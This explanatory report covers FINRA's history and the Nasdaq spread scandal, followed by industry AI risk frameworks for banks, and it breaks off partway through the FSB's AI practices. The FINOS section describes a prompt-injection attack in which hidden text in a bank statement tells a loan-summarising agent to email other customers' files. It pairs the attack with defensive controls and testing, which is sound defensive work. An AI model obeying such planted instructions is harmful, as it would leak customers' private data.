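Unlike British banks, which could stay out of the refund code, almost every American firm that trades securities for the public must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit company that the SEC supervises. FINRA has roughly 3,200 member firms and can expel them.

FINRA and its predecessor have regulated brokers since 1939. They built a large inspection force and a public record of brokers' misconduct, but in the early 1990s the predecessor failed to investigate dealers who were keeping customers' trading costs high.

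### A club with a price advantage

In the 1930s brokers traded many shares and bonds over the counter instead of on an exchange. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 relied on exchanges to police their own members, but over-the-counter brokers had no equivalent body. The SEC largely drafted a bill to allow one, and Senator Francis Maloney introduced it in January 1938. A committee drawn mostly from large firms then revised the bill, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*.

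The Maloney Act let a brokers' association register with the SEC and make binding rules for its members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. Firms could refuse to join, but members could buy from one another at wholesale prices while outsiders had to pay retail. A member might buy a bond for $98 and sell it to a customer for $100, but an outsider paid $100 for the same bond and made no profit at that price. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* describes the arrangement as "government-sanctioned cartelization of the industry". By 1962 about 4,750 of the country's 5,785 registered brokers had joined, and in 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for almost all the others.

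The government originally expected to stay in the background. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the act passed, said it would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1975 Congress expanded the SEC's power to approve and change the industry's rules and to review its disciplinary decisions. The Cato Institute calls this shift the "federalization of self-regulation".

In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. Small firms lost some of their voting power under the new by-laws, and every member received $35,000 as part of the deal.

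### How FINRA makes and enforces rules

FINRA's board has more public members than industry members. Firms elect seven of the industry members, with seats reserved for small, medium and large firms. FINRA gets most of its money from fees based on each firm's revenue, staff numbers and trading.

To change a rule, FINRA files the new text with the SEC, which usually invites public comment and then approves or rejects it. Uncontroversial changes can take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC can also rewrite or delete a FINRA rule on its own initiative. The law forbids rules that fix minimum profits or discriminate unfairly among customers or brokers, which makes it harder for members to run the organisation as a cartel.

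FINRA's examiners inspect firms, and its enforcement lawyers bring cases against those that break the rules. Many firms settle. If a case is contested, a hearing officer employed by FINRA usually hears it with two people from the industry. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, and the board may review the council's decision. The firm or broker then has 30 days to apply to the SEC, which generally won't hear anyone who skipped the council, as SEC (2025) notes. The SEC can uphold, change or cancel the penalty, and the case can then go to a federal appeals court, according to *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026).

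FINRA also has a faster process for matters such as unpaid fees or disobedience of an earlier order. A firm that ignores FINRA's notice can lose its membership within one to three weeks. If a firm asks for a hearing and loses, it has no right to appeal to the council.

### The missing eighths

The NASD also owned Nasdaq, an electronic stock market, and regulated the dealers who traded there. These dealers, or market makers, quoted one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it. The gap between the two, called the spread, was their main source of profit. Share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so competition could in principle push the spread down to 12.5 cents.

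Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined quotes from 1991 for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers hardly ever used odd eighths such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. They quoted in quarters, so the spread was at least 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them at unchanged quotes lost at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Trading volume and other ordinary influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, and Christie and Schultz asked whether dealers were tacitly colluding.

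National newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads fell by nearly half. The same happened with Apple the next trading day. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that almost all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft changed their quotes in unison.

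*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (Godek, 1996) offered a more innocent explanation. Many brokers sent their customers' orders to a favoured dealer, who matched the best available price, so a dealer who narrowed the spread would win little extra business. This could explain why spreads were wide, but it does not easily explain why nearly every dealer in Microsoft narrowed them on the same day, just after the story reached the newspapers.

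The SEC investigated for more than 18 months and reviewed thousands of hours of taped conversations. It found that dealers treated avoiding odd eighths as a professional norm, and sometimes harassed or refused to trade with colleagues who broke it. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case in July 1996, though it found no evidence that all the dealers had ever met and expressly agreed on the practice.

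The NASD had known about the practice since at least 1990 and had not properly investigated it, according to SEC (1996). Dealers had too much influence over its rules, enforcement and decisions about which firms to admit. For instance, the NASD was lax when dealers refused to trade at the prices they had advertised.

The SEC had its own reasons to be embarrassed, because its staff had described similar behaviour in a 1963 study, including dealers who shared customers' trading information and failed to honour their quotes. The staff also warned that competition among over-the-counter dealers might be partly illusory. The SEC nevertheless continued to rely on that competition as a safeguard, although it introduced rules to make prices more visible.

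The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings, and promised to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. It gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board and put regulation and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries. It later sold Nasdaq. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

New SEC rules also addressed the problem directly. From January 1997 dealers had to show customers' orders to the market when those orders offered a better price than the dealers' own. Nasdaq also began displaying prices that dealers had shown only on private electronic networks, which Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) consider the most significant change. Michael Barclay and colleagues (1999) found that spreads fell by about 30% when stocks came under the new rules. The NASD, an industry body, had to amend its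 own rulebook to put the SEC's rules into effect.

### Brokers with a record

FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories in a free database called BrokerCheck. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used it in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) to follow about 1.2 million financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. They counted regulatory penalties, customer complaints that ended in a payment, dismissals over alleged wrongdoing and similar events. About 7% of advisers had at least one such event on their record, and roughly a third of those had more than one. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

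About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, so nearly three-quarters of offenders remained in the business. The firms that hired the advisers who had lost their jobs tended to have more offenders on staff already.

Some of these people probably deserved to stay. A firm may settle a weak complaint because fighting it would cost more, and one settlement seldom justifies ending a career. But FINRA had the names of the repeat offenders and their employers all along, and it didn't begin applying a rule until 2022 under which firms with unusually bad records may have to set money aside for customers' claims.

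FINRA compares better with the government on inspections. Investment advisers, who manage clients' money for a fee, have no equivalent of FINRA, and the SEC oversees the larger ones directly. In 2011 the SEC inspected about 8% of the advisers it oversaw, while the SEC, FINRA or another industry body inspected more than half of brokers. Inspections don't guarantee good conduct, but there would probably have been far fewer inspections of brokers without the industry's money.

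FINRA's fines fell from about $88 million in 2023 to about $59 million in 2024. A few large cases can change the annual total, so the fall alone is weak evidence that enforcement weakened. In 2025 FINRA began a broad review of its rules, called FINRA Forward, to modernise them and remove unnecessary burdens. That September its board voted to replace a rule requiring frequent day traders to keep at least $25,000 in their margin accounts, which let customers borrow from their broker. The change still needed the SEC's approval.

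The review has since extended to enforcement, where FINRA appears open to outside recommendations. Experts said in Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* that these could give firms more transparency, more chances to defend themselves and easier credit for cooperating. The changes would help firms under investigation. Customers would benefit if cases also finished sooner, but they could lose if cooperation became an easy way to avoid a penalty.

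### A private company with public power

A firm that FINRA expels can no longer do most brokerage business, because the law requires membership. Critics argue that the power to expel firms is government power and that a private company cannot hold it without proper accountability.

One constitutional argument against FINRA relies on the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving government power to a private body unless public officials keep control. Another relies on the Appointments Clause, which governs how officers of the United States are appointed. Because FINRA hires its own hearing officers, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Kielczewski v. SEC* (2026) asks an appeals court to throw out penalties they imposed. Morgan's *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same argument against proposals to copy FINRA for AI. Critics also claim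 a right to a jury, citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that gave that right to people the SEC seeks to fine for fraud.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has had the most success against FINRA. In March 2022, a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and charged them unfair prices. It ordered the firm to repay more than $2.3 million and stop the violations. Alpine sued in October 2022. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that FINRA began fast-track proceedings in April 2023 to expel Alpine for allegedly breaking the order more than 35,000 times.

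In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington issued a limited injunction barring FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had passed. The court thought Alpine would probably win its nondelegation argument on this point, because an immediate expulsion could put it out of business before any public official had considered the case. It did not hold that FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional.

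Alpine wanted a broader ruling, but on 2 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal. According to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025), the Justice Department had argued that the case was a poor one to take because Alpine had already won relief on its nondelegation claim.

On the same day, FINRA filed a rule change that generally delays the expulsion of a firm until the SEC has reviewed it. The change covers ordinary disciplinary cases as well as the fast-track ones the court considered. It does not cover individuals, so if FINRA bars a broker from the industry, the bar can still take effect before the SEC reviews it. Because a bar can end a broker's career, much as expulsion can put a firm out of business, FINRA may face the same nondelegation argument again.

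FINRA's defenders reply that the SEC's supervision cures any constitutional defect. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell accepted that argument when she dismissed Alpine's suit. She held that FINRA was a private body whose rules the SEC could rewrite and whose penalties it could overturn, so FINRA's staff did not need government appointments. She ruled that Alpine's claim to a jury trial belonged in an appeals court. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

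Howell also said that the industry had set up the NASD "without any government intervention". This is true only in the narrow sense that no agency founded it. The SEC had largely drafted the law behind the association, whose charter listed registration under that law as one of its purposes.

The reply also depends on how well the SEC supervises. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers against FINRA, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review was "symbolic at best", because it relied on an inadequate record from FINRA's own proceedings. His work gives him an interest in saying so, but the SEC's conduct has sometimes supported his criticism. In 2021 an annuity seller asked the SEC to change or abolish three FINRA rules on arbitration. The SEC refused, and in July 2026 an appeals court found that it had not given a reasoned explanation, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit remands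 SEC’s denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge* (2026).

FINRA still faces other legal challenges. In June 2026, a different appeals court held that FINRA could discipline a brokerage's owner who had never registered with it. The court also raised doubts about deciding such cases without juries (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). Two more brokerages had sued FINRA in Delaware that April.

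More SEC review would make FINRA easier to defend in court, but it would also remove some of the speed that is supposed to justify private regulation. The Cato Institute describes this as a conflict between fixing the constitutional problem and the reason for having a private regulator. FINRA filed its original complaint against Alpine in 2019, and the firm was still fighting in court seven years later, which delayed a resolution for its customers.

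### What the industry and the government each supplied

Brokers supplied money, staff and knowledge of their own trade, and they wrote some rules that went beyond the law. The NASD told brokers in 1939 to recommend only investments that suited the customer, decades before the SEC set a comparable general standard. In 2020 the SEC began requiring brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary investors when recommending investments. FINRA then stopped applying its suitability rule to recommendations the new standard covered.

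The government made it costly, and eventually illegal, for most brokers to stay outside the system. It also forced the NASD to act against its most influential members, which it had failed to do on its own. Better governance may have helped afterwards, but the new board arrived at the same time as new trading rules and more funding for surveillance, so it is hard to say how much.

Formal supervision wasn't enough by itself. The SEC had the power to change the NASD's rules throughout the years when dealers avoided odd eighths. Some spreads then fell by almost half within a day because newspapers reported what two academics had found. The academics could do this research because the quotes were available to outsiders, as brokers' disciplinary records are now.

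### The four answers

The SEC and large brokerages shaped the Maloney Act, and the industry's association wrote most of the detailed rules under it. Those rules gained force because members had a price advantage and, later, because membership became compulsory. The SEC kept the private regulator but took more control of it, and replaced or supplemented its rules where dealers' interests conflicted with customers'.

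Self-regulation probably raised the minimum standard among over-the-counter brokers, since the SEC had little ability to inspect thousands of small firms in 1939. On Nasdaq in the early 1990s, it probably reduced investor protection. A regulator less dependent on the dealers would have had more reason to investigate what the NASD already knew, though the SEC's own slowness suggests that such a regulator might still have taken years.

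## The AI control framework written by American banks

The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, publishes standards that banks can download for free. Unlike FINRA, which can expel a firm that breaks its rules, the institute has no power over the banks that use its standards. Its cybersecurity standard still gained influence in 2025, when federal bank regulators withdrew their own tool and mentioned the institute's as an alternative. The institute has since co-written a similar standard for AI, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the Treasury released in February 2026.

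### The cybersecurity Profile

The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, published the first version of the cybersecurity Profile in 2018, and the Cyber Risk Institute later took it over. Banks supervised by several agencies had complained that each agency asked about the same safeguards in different words. The Profile combined those questions into one list, organised like NIST's cybersecurity framework, so a bank could collect its evidence once and show it to every agency.

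The regulators withdrew their Cybersecurity Assessment Tool in August 2025. By then, NIST had revised its framework and the federal cybersecurity agency had published its own goals. The FFIEC told banks to use those government documents directly, and mentioned the Profile only among industry tools they "may also consider". The credit union regulator kept its own version of the tool.

The regulators stopped well short of adopting the Profile. Government alternatives remained, and a good score on the Profile did not protect a bank if an examiner found something wrong. But the regulators no longer update a tool of their own that might reveal a safeguard missing from the Profile.

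The Cyber Risk Institute's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, explains that the institute's AI framework links to the Profile so that firms can extend the assessments they already run. A bank that uses the Profile therefore has a reason to choose this framework over a rival, even a better one.

### The banks, regulators and consultants behind it

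Two groups led the work on the AI framework, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. One was the coordinating council, which has more than 70 member organisations, including JPMorganChase, Mastercard and a life insurers' association. Its chair is Deborah Guild of the bank PNC. The other was a committee of 18 federal and state regulatory bodies, including the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, led by a Treasury official. The two groups credited the Cyber Risk Institute as a co-author.

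KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) describes the hundred-odd participating institutions as ranging from community banks and credit unions to multinational banks, investment firms and insurers, and credits NIST with a "pivotal role". The description is detailed, but KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, contributed to the framework and now makes money by helping banks adopt it.

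Neither American Banker nor KPMG names a consumer group, a civil rights organisation or anyone else representing borrowers among the participants. Some regulators on the committee have a duty to protect consumers, but Britain went further with its refund code and gave consumer groups as many seats as banks. Wrongly rejecting a creditworthy applicant loses the bank a little business but may prevent the applicant from buying a house. A representative of applicants might have pushed for a limit on wrongful rejections or a right to have a person reconsider the decision.

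The U.S. Treasury said the framework and the accompanying glossary would support "quicker and more widespread adoption of AI" in finance, and its chief AI officer said they would help institutions "move faster". The Treasury also mentioned consumer protection, and good safeguards can serve both aims. But people writing a framework to speed up adoption are unlikely to say much about decisions that banks shouldn't use AI for at all.

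### Taking a lending system through the framework

The framework consists of a questionnaire, a matrix of 230 control objectives, a guidebook and a reference guide with examples. It follows the structure of NIST's general AI framework, published in January 2023, which sorts the work into four functions. KPMG gives the number of objectives under each function. The example objectives below come from Illinois Lawyer Now (2026), in which lawyers at the firm Taft summarise ten of them.

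| Function | Purpose | Objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies and responsibilities | 81 | Write a policy on acceptable uses of AI |
| Map | Identify a system's uses and risks | 47 | Document how the firm finds and manages legal risks |
| Measure | Test and track the risks | 59 | Examine privacy risks and record the results |
| Manage | Act on the risks | 43 | Monitor suppliers and their compliance with contracts |

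Suppose a regional bank buys a system that approves or rejects personal loans without a human decision. The bank starts with the questionnaire. Staff compare its practices with written descriptions in six areas: business impact, governance, how it deploys AI, its use of outside suppliers, its goals, and the sensitivity of its data. The result places the whole bank, rather than the lending system, in one of four stages:

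- **Initial:** AI has no part in critical functions or business decisions.
- **Minimal:** AI does low-risk work, away from customers and sensitive data.
- **Evolving:** AI drives some outcomes, but not critical business decisions.
- **Embedded:** AI makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data, and the organisation uses it widely.

The bank's lending system decides on small personal loans by itself, using applicants' financial records, which fits the Embedded stage. But that stage also describes wide use of AI, and this is the bank's only AI system. The Evolving stage fits the bank's limited use of AI but not the loan decisions. The bank assesses its own stage, and only 21 objectives apply at the Initial stage, while all 230 apply at the Embedded stage. Staff who want less work might persuade themselves that a small personal loan isn't a critical decision. Embedded is the safer choice,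 since using little AI elsewhere doesn't reduce the harm to an applicant who is wrongly rejected.

The bank might then apply three of the matrix's objectives as follows. The first two appear in the Taft lawyers' summary, and American Banker describes the third.

| Control objective | What the bank does | Evidence it could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Build legal requirements into AI policies and operations | Makes sure the system can produce the specific reasons for rejection that federal lending law requires | The legal review, and a sample of rejection letters checked against the system's records |
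| Assess outside suppliers before choosing one | Compares suppliers on security, privacy and contract terms | The comparison, the supplier's test results and the signed contract |
| Design a way to shut the system down | Lets named staff stop the system and send applications to human loan officers | The log of a timed shutdown test |

The reference guide runs to more than 400 pages and gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, or 1,150 sample controls in all. The controls are only illustrations, and KPMG warns that following them does not guarantee that a bank will satisfy its regulators or auditors. It also advises banks to weigh the value of any evidence against the cost of producing it. This advice is sensible for a small bank, but a bank could also use it as an excuse to skip the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

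The quality of the evidence matters more than the amount. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) expects examiners to ask who owns each control, which computer system enforces it and what shows that it works. It argues that a bank will be in a weaker position if its answer is in "a policy binder rather than in a system log". Knight Capital, for example, had a $2 million account limit, but the limit could not stop an order. A log of a shutdown test would show that the lending system's off switch works, and not only that the bank intended to have one, as a policy would.

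### Many processes, few numbers

The ten objectives that the Taft lawyers summarise all require a process, in which the bank must write a policy, document its risks, consult the people affected, track customers' consent or monitor its suppliers. None sets a measurable threshold, such as a maximum error rate or a deadline for fixing a fault.

Ten objectives out of 230 is a small sample, and the lawyers picked ones that legal counsel could help with, which probably favours paperwork. If a quarter of the 230 set thresholds, even ten chosen at random would include none of them about one time in twenty. But KPMG describes control objectives in general as "distinct policies, processes, or operational steps", which suggests that the ten are fairly typical. Where thresholds do come up, the bank sets them. Lowenstein Sandler says, for example, that institutions must define their own thresholds for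 how well they can explain their AI's decisions, in proportion to the risk.

Suppose two banks check every three months whether their lending systems treat men and women differently. One investigates when approval rates for similar applicants differ by two percentage points, the other only when they differ by 15. Both have a testing process, a responsible manager and a record of the results. An examiner who checks only for those things would rate the banks equally, although women applying to the second bank have much less protection.

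The White House circular favours performance standards, which specify a result. The objective to write an acceptable use policy does nearly the opposite, since it specifies a document and leaves the result to the bank.

There are good reasons not to set numerical limits in a framework for every financial firm in the country. An error rate that is reasonable for fraud alerts, which a customer can clear up with a phone call, would be far too high for mortgage decisions. The futures industry left order limits to each firm for much the same reason. A compromise would be to require every bank to write down its own limits, justify them and record each time a system exceeds them. Examiners could then compare the limits of similar banks and question the lenient ones.

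### What the bank regulators left out

On 17 April 2026, two months after the Treasury released the framework, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their guidance on the models that banks use to make estimates and decisions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks should develop, test, monitor and control these models. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving." The agencies said they would ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems.

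The agencies also weakened the guidance for the models it does cover. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies promised not to criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The April guidance covers the regional bank's lending system if it uses conventional statistics to score applicants, but not if the bank replaces it with one built on a large language model, even though the new system may be harder to test. Federal lending law applies to both systems, but the guidance would no longer help an examiner judge whether the bank had tested the new one properly. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (American Banker, 2026) concluded that bankers would have to sort out many of the concerns about agentic AI themselves.

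The decision also removed part of the basis for the industry framework. KPMG calls the framework a supplement to existing standards and lists among its sources the Federal Reserve's 2011 model guidance, which the agencies withdrew in April. A bank that had planned to use the framework in addition to the regulators' expectations now had fewer of those expectations to follow.

FINRA gave stockbrokers a clearer answer. According to Taft, it said in its 2026 oversight report that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. It recommended that brokers test these systems and monitor users' prompts and the systems' responses.

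Bank regulators have since become more active. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that they were questioning banks about AI but were not yet prescriptive. Pape's (2026) *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* reported that the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks.

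That autumn the OCC filled much of the gap for the banks it supervises. OCC (2026) is a guide for examiners on "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for all AI, and focuses on generative and agentic systems. It lists lending decisions and customer service among the uses examiners may review. Its sixteen components cover subjects also found in the industry framework, such as suppliers, privacy and testing. The agency wrote the guide with the help of AI and expects to update it regularly.

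The banks' questionnaire places a whole institution in a stage, whereas the OCC suggests in its guide that banks classify each system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has handed over and how closely people supervise it. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos. This approach suits the regional bank better, because its one lending system would receive close attention even though the bank uses little other AI. The OCC words its guide cautiously, however, writing that controls "could increase" with the potential consequences, and examiners must use their judgement.

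### How much force it has

The framework is voluntary. American Banker wrote that it was "explicitly mandating" shutdown mechanisms, but banks can ignore it without breaking any rule. Several law firms nevertheless expect banks to be measured against it. Lowenstein Sandler predicts that examiners will organise their questions around frameworks like this one, and that state regulators will use it as a guide to good practice even if federal oversight is less aggressive. Taft says more cautiously that it may become a standard for evaluating firms. Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have a reason to tell clients that the framework matters.

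So far the framework has less visible support from bank regulators than the Profile had. The FFIEC named the Profile in a statement and hosted a webinar on it. Neither the April bulletin nor the executive summary of the OCC's guide names the AI framework. But regulators sat on the committee that helped develop the framework, so examiners may well know it. Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* reports that the glossary is also meant for examiners.

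Examiners may also have less power to press banks on AI than the lawyers assume. The agencies have promised not to criticise banks for departing from the agencies' own model guidance, so they could hardly criticise a bank just for departing from the industry's. They have also raised the threshold for supervisory criticism in general. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to drop these limits on examiners because of the growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

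Others think the existing powers could go further. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely. State attorneys general want Congress to act. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) describes their position as the opposite of the federal agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance.

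Contracts could give the framework force before examiners do. It is intended for banks' suppliers as well as banks, so a large bank could require an AI company to meet the relevant objectives. Courts could also give it force. A customer suing a bank could cite the framework as a description of what careful banks do, and the bank could offer its completed matrix in its defense. American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker.

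### Arguments for and against the framework

The Cyber Risk Institute mainly argues that NIST's framework is too abstract for a bank to put into practice. One of NIST's most detailed statements is that legal requirements for AI "are understood, managed, and documented", which almost any bank would say is true of its own. The institute added an objective under that statement to update policies, bring daily practice into line and keep checking compliance as the law changes, along with sample controls and evidence. A manager can assign those tasks to someone, and an auditor can check whether that person did them.

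Smaller banks may have the most to gain from the framework. David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd told American Banker that it was unclear whether small and midsize firms could reasonably manage the risks of AI from outside suppliers. A community bank has little bargaining power over a large AI company, but the company has a stronger reason to prepare proper answers if thousands of banks ask the same questions about its data.

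The Cyber Risk Institute also wants regulators to put less emphasis on explaining how AI reaches its decisions. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, it argued that banks may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model arrived at an answer, and it proposed relying mainly on testing, monitoring and limits on what the model can do. This is reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but less convincing for loans, because a rejected applicant is entitled to specific reasons. Even if the model has an excellent record on other people's applications, she needs those reasons to know whether to pay off her credit card or correct an error in her file. If a bank can't get reliable reasons from a model, it can use a simpler one.

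Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told American Banker that the guidance should require automatic circuit breakers to disconnect AI agents that exceed set limits. The magazine judged that the objective on shutdown mechanisms met this request. But a mechanism that a person has to activate isn't automatic, and Knight Capital's losses showed how expensive a delay can be.

The framework also offers little protection against a failure that hits many banks at once. Every bank could complete all 230 objectives and still depend on the same AI model, so one fault could disrupt them all. The Cyber Risk Institute acknowledges this problem and says it requires coordinated oversight of the whole system, since practices at individual institutions may not be enough. The framework cannot provide that oversight, so the work falls to regulators.

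Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* says the Treasury planned four further publications, on subjects including governance, transparency, data practices, fraud and digital identity. The coordinating council has also proposed a data label. The Treasury had suggested in 2024 that AI suppliers provide one, similar to the nutrition label on food, showing what data they used to train a model and where it came from. The Cyber Risk Institute wants banks to keep a related record, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models, software and data behind each system. If someone discovers a flaw in a widely used model, a bank with such a list can quickly identify which of its systems are at risk.

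In August 2026 JPMorgan extended the effort to other industries through a coalition. Banks need help from those industries because they buy much of their AI and cannot label data that a supplier won't describe. The label and the coalition will be more useful if suppliers have to describe their data to make a sale.

### The four answers

The coordinating council and the Cyber Risk Institute wrote the framework with financial firms, consultants and government agencies. The named participants don't include consumer groups. The framework remains voluntary. Contracts, examinations and lawsuits may give it more force, but so far this is mostly a prediction by law firms. Federal regulators have neither adopted nor rejected it. The OCC's later guide covers many of the same subjects but classifies risk by system instead of by institution.

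The framework is only ten months old, and its effect on outcomes is unknown. A bank's completed matrix would show what procedures the bank has, but not whether its customers fare better. Mortgage lending may offer the first useful evidence, because American lenders already report data on whom they approve and reject. Researchers could compare lenders before and after they adopted the framework, but only if the lenders disclosed when they adopted it and which decisions they gave to AI.

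The framework probably improves controls at banks that would otherwise have written down very little, particularly smaller ones. In April 2026 the main alternative for generative AI was NIST's general framework, because the bank regulators had left generative AI out of their guidance. They cited the technology's newness, and there is no sign that the industry's work persuaded them to wait. The OCC published its guide for national banks within the year. The framework could still keep protection weak later if examiners accept a completed matrix as proof of safety and don't ask how many mistakes the lending system makes.

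## Banks' open-source AI controls and the Financial Stability Board's guidance

Some banks are now working through the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), a non-profit under the Linux Foundation, to write AI safeguards that software can check automatically. By contrast, a bank can complete a questionnaire about its AI without changing any of its software. FINOS publishes its work online, where anyone can suggest changes.

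In July 2026 FINOS asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to recognise such safeguards in its AI guidance. The FSB had published a draft in June and issued the final text in October, so FINOS's requests can be compared with the final text.

### A catalogue of risks and a set of cloud controls

FINOS's AI Governance Framework pairs a catalogue of risks with safeguards against them. FINOS (2025) announced the first full version that June. It had 18 categories of risk and 17 controls, far fewer than the 230 control objectives in the Cyber Risk Institute's framework. Member banks contributed step-by-step instructions for testing. By July 2026 the catalogue also covered at least six risks specific to AI agents.

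FINOS launched a second project, Common Controls for AI Services, in June 2025. Banking Dive reported that Citi, Morgan Stanley, Royal Bank of Canada and BMO would write the controls with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud. The project aims to give developers a toolkit that checks compliance in real time. It builds on the framework and on cloud computing controls that Citi contributed in 2023, according to BizTech's *Financial Services Works Toward Common AI Controls for Streamlined Compliance* (2025).

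### One hidden instruction and three safeguards

Prompt injection is an attack that hides hostile instructions in something an AI model reads. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to summarise loan applications. A criminal submits a bank statement with instructions, in white text on a white background, to email other customers' files to an outside address. A loan officer wouldn't see the instructions, but the agent might follow them.

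FINOS's catalogue includes this kind of attack under risk RI-25, "Tool Chain Manipulation and Injection". A tool here is anything the agent can operate, such as an email account or a customer database. FINOS's *Response to Consultation* points to several safeguards, which the bank might apply like this:

| Safeguard | Automated check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (MI-18): the agent gets only the tools it needs | Before each software release, a program compares the agent's permissions with an approved list and blocks the release if email has been added | The agent misuses a tool it is allowed to have |
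| Tool chain validation (MI-19): software checks the agent's requests and their order | The system refuses a request to open another applicant's file | A harmful request looks normal |
| Human approval checkpoint | The system holds certain actions until a named employee approves them | The employee approves without reading |

The bank would also plant hidden instructions in test documents and count how often the agent followed them. Even if the agent resists 99% of attacks, a criminal who submits 100 documents has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming each attempt is independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Removing the agent's access to email stops it from emailing files even when hidden instructions fool it.

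Permissions wouldn't stop the hidden text from making the agent describe the applicant as a low risk, because the agent has to be allowed to write summaries. The bank would need another defence, such as having a loan officer check the figures against the original documents.

Automated checks are better than a policy that nobody tests. FINOS also has a tool called CALM, which records an approved system design in a form that software can compare with the system the bank runs. At Knight Capital, a similar comparison might have found the one server without the new code. But someone still has to decide what to approve, because the check will pass if the approved list includes email.

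### Suppliers who write their own requirements

FINOS wants cloud companies to be able to "attest once, inherit everywhere". Each company would show once that it met the common controls, and all its bank customers could rely on the result. This would save work, as a shared questionnaire does, but any mistake in the attestation would affect every bank that relied on it.

EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* told the FSB that there is a gap between what organisations attest to and what independent assessors observe. EthicAI sells such assessments, so it has an interest in saying this. Any such gap would matter more if a hundred banks relied on one company's statement.

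The cloud companies are also helping to write controls that their own products must meet. They know what their systems can do, and controls written without them might be unworkable. But they have a reason to favour controls they already meet and to resist those that would make it easier for banks to switch to a competitor. The banks are a useful counterweight because they are large customers who would suffer from a breach. Gabriele Columbro, who runs FINOS, told BizTech that the partners represent the full value chain, but the participants BizTech names are banks, technology companies and their contractors, and none of them represents the people whose loan applications an AI might process.

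Organisations can also gain some influence over priorities by providing money. When FINOS announced the framework, it invited organisations to pledge seed funding and "shape the 2025-26 project roadmap". Its open process has an advantage over the card networks' private drafting because the history of edits is public. A researcher could use that history to check whether cloud companies' employees had weakened controls or opposed stricter ones, but not to find out what people agreed in meetings.

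### The 12 practices

The FSB published its draft on 10 June 2026. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* connects it to growing concern about cyber attacks, prompted in part by Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model. The final version came out on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026) lists its 12 practices, which cover the same subjects as those in the draft:

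1. **Strategy:** match the use of AI to the firm's aims and its appetite for risk, with oversight from senior leaders.
2. **Accountability:** decide who is responsible for AI and its risks.
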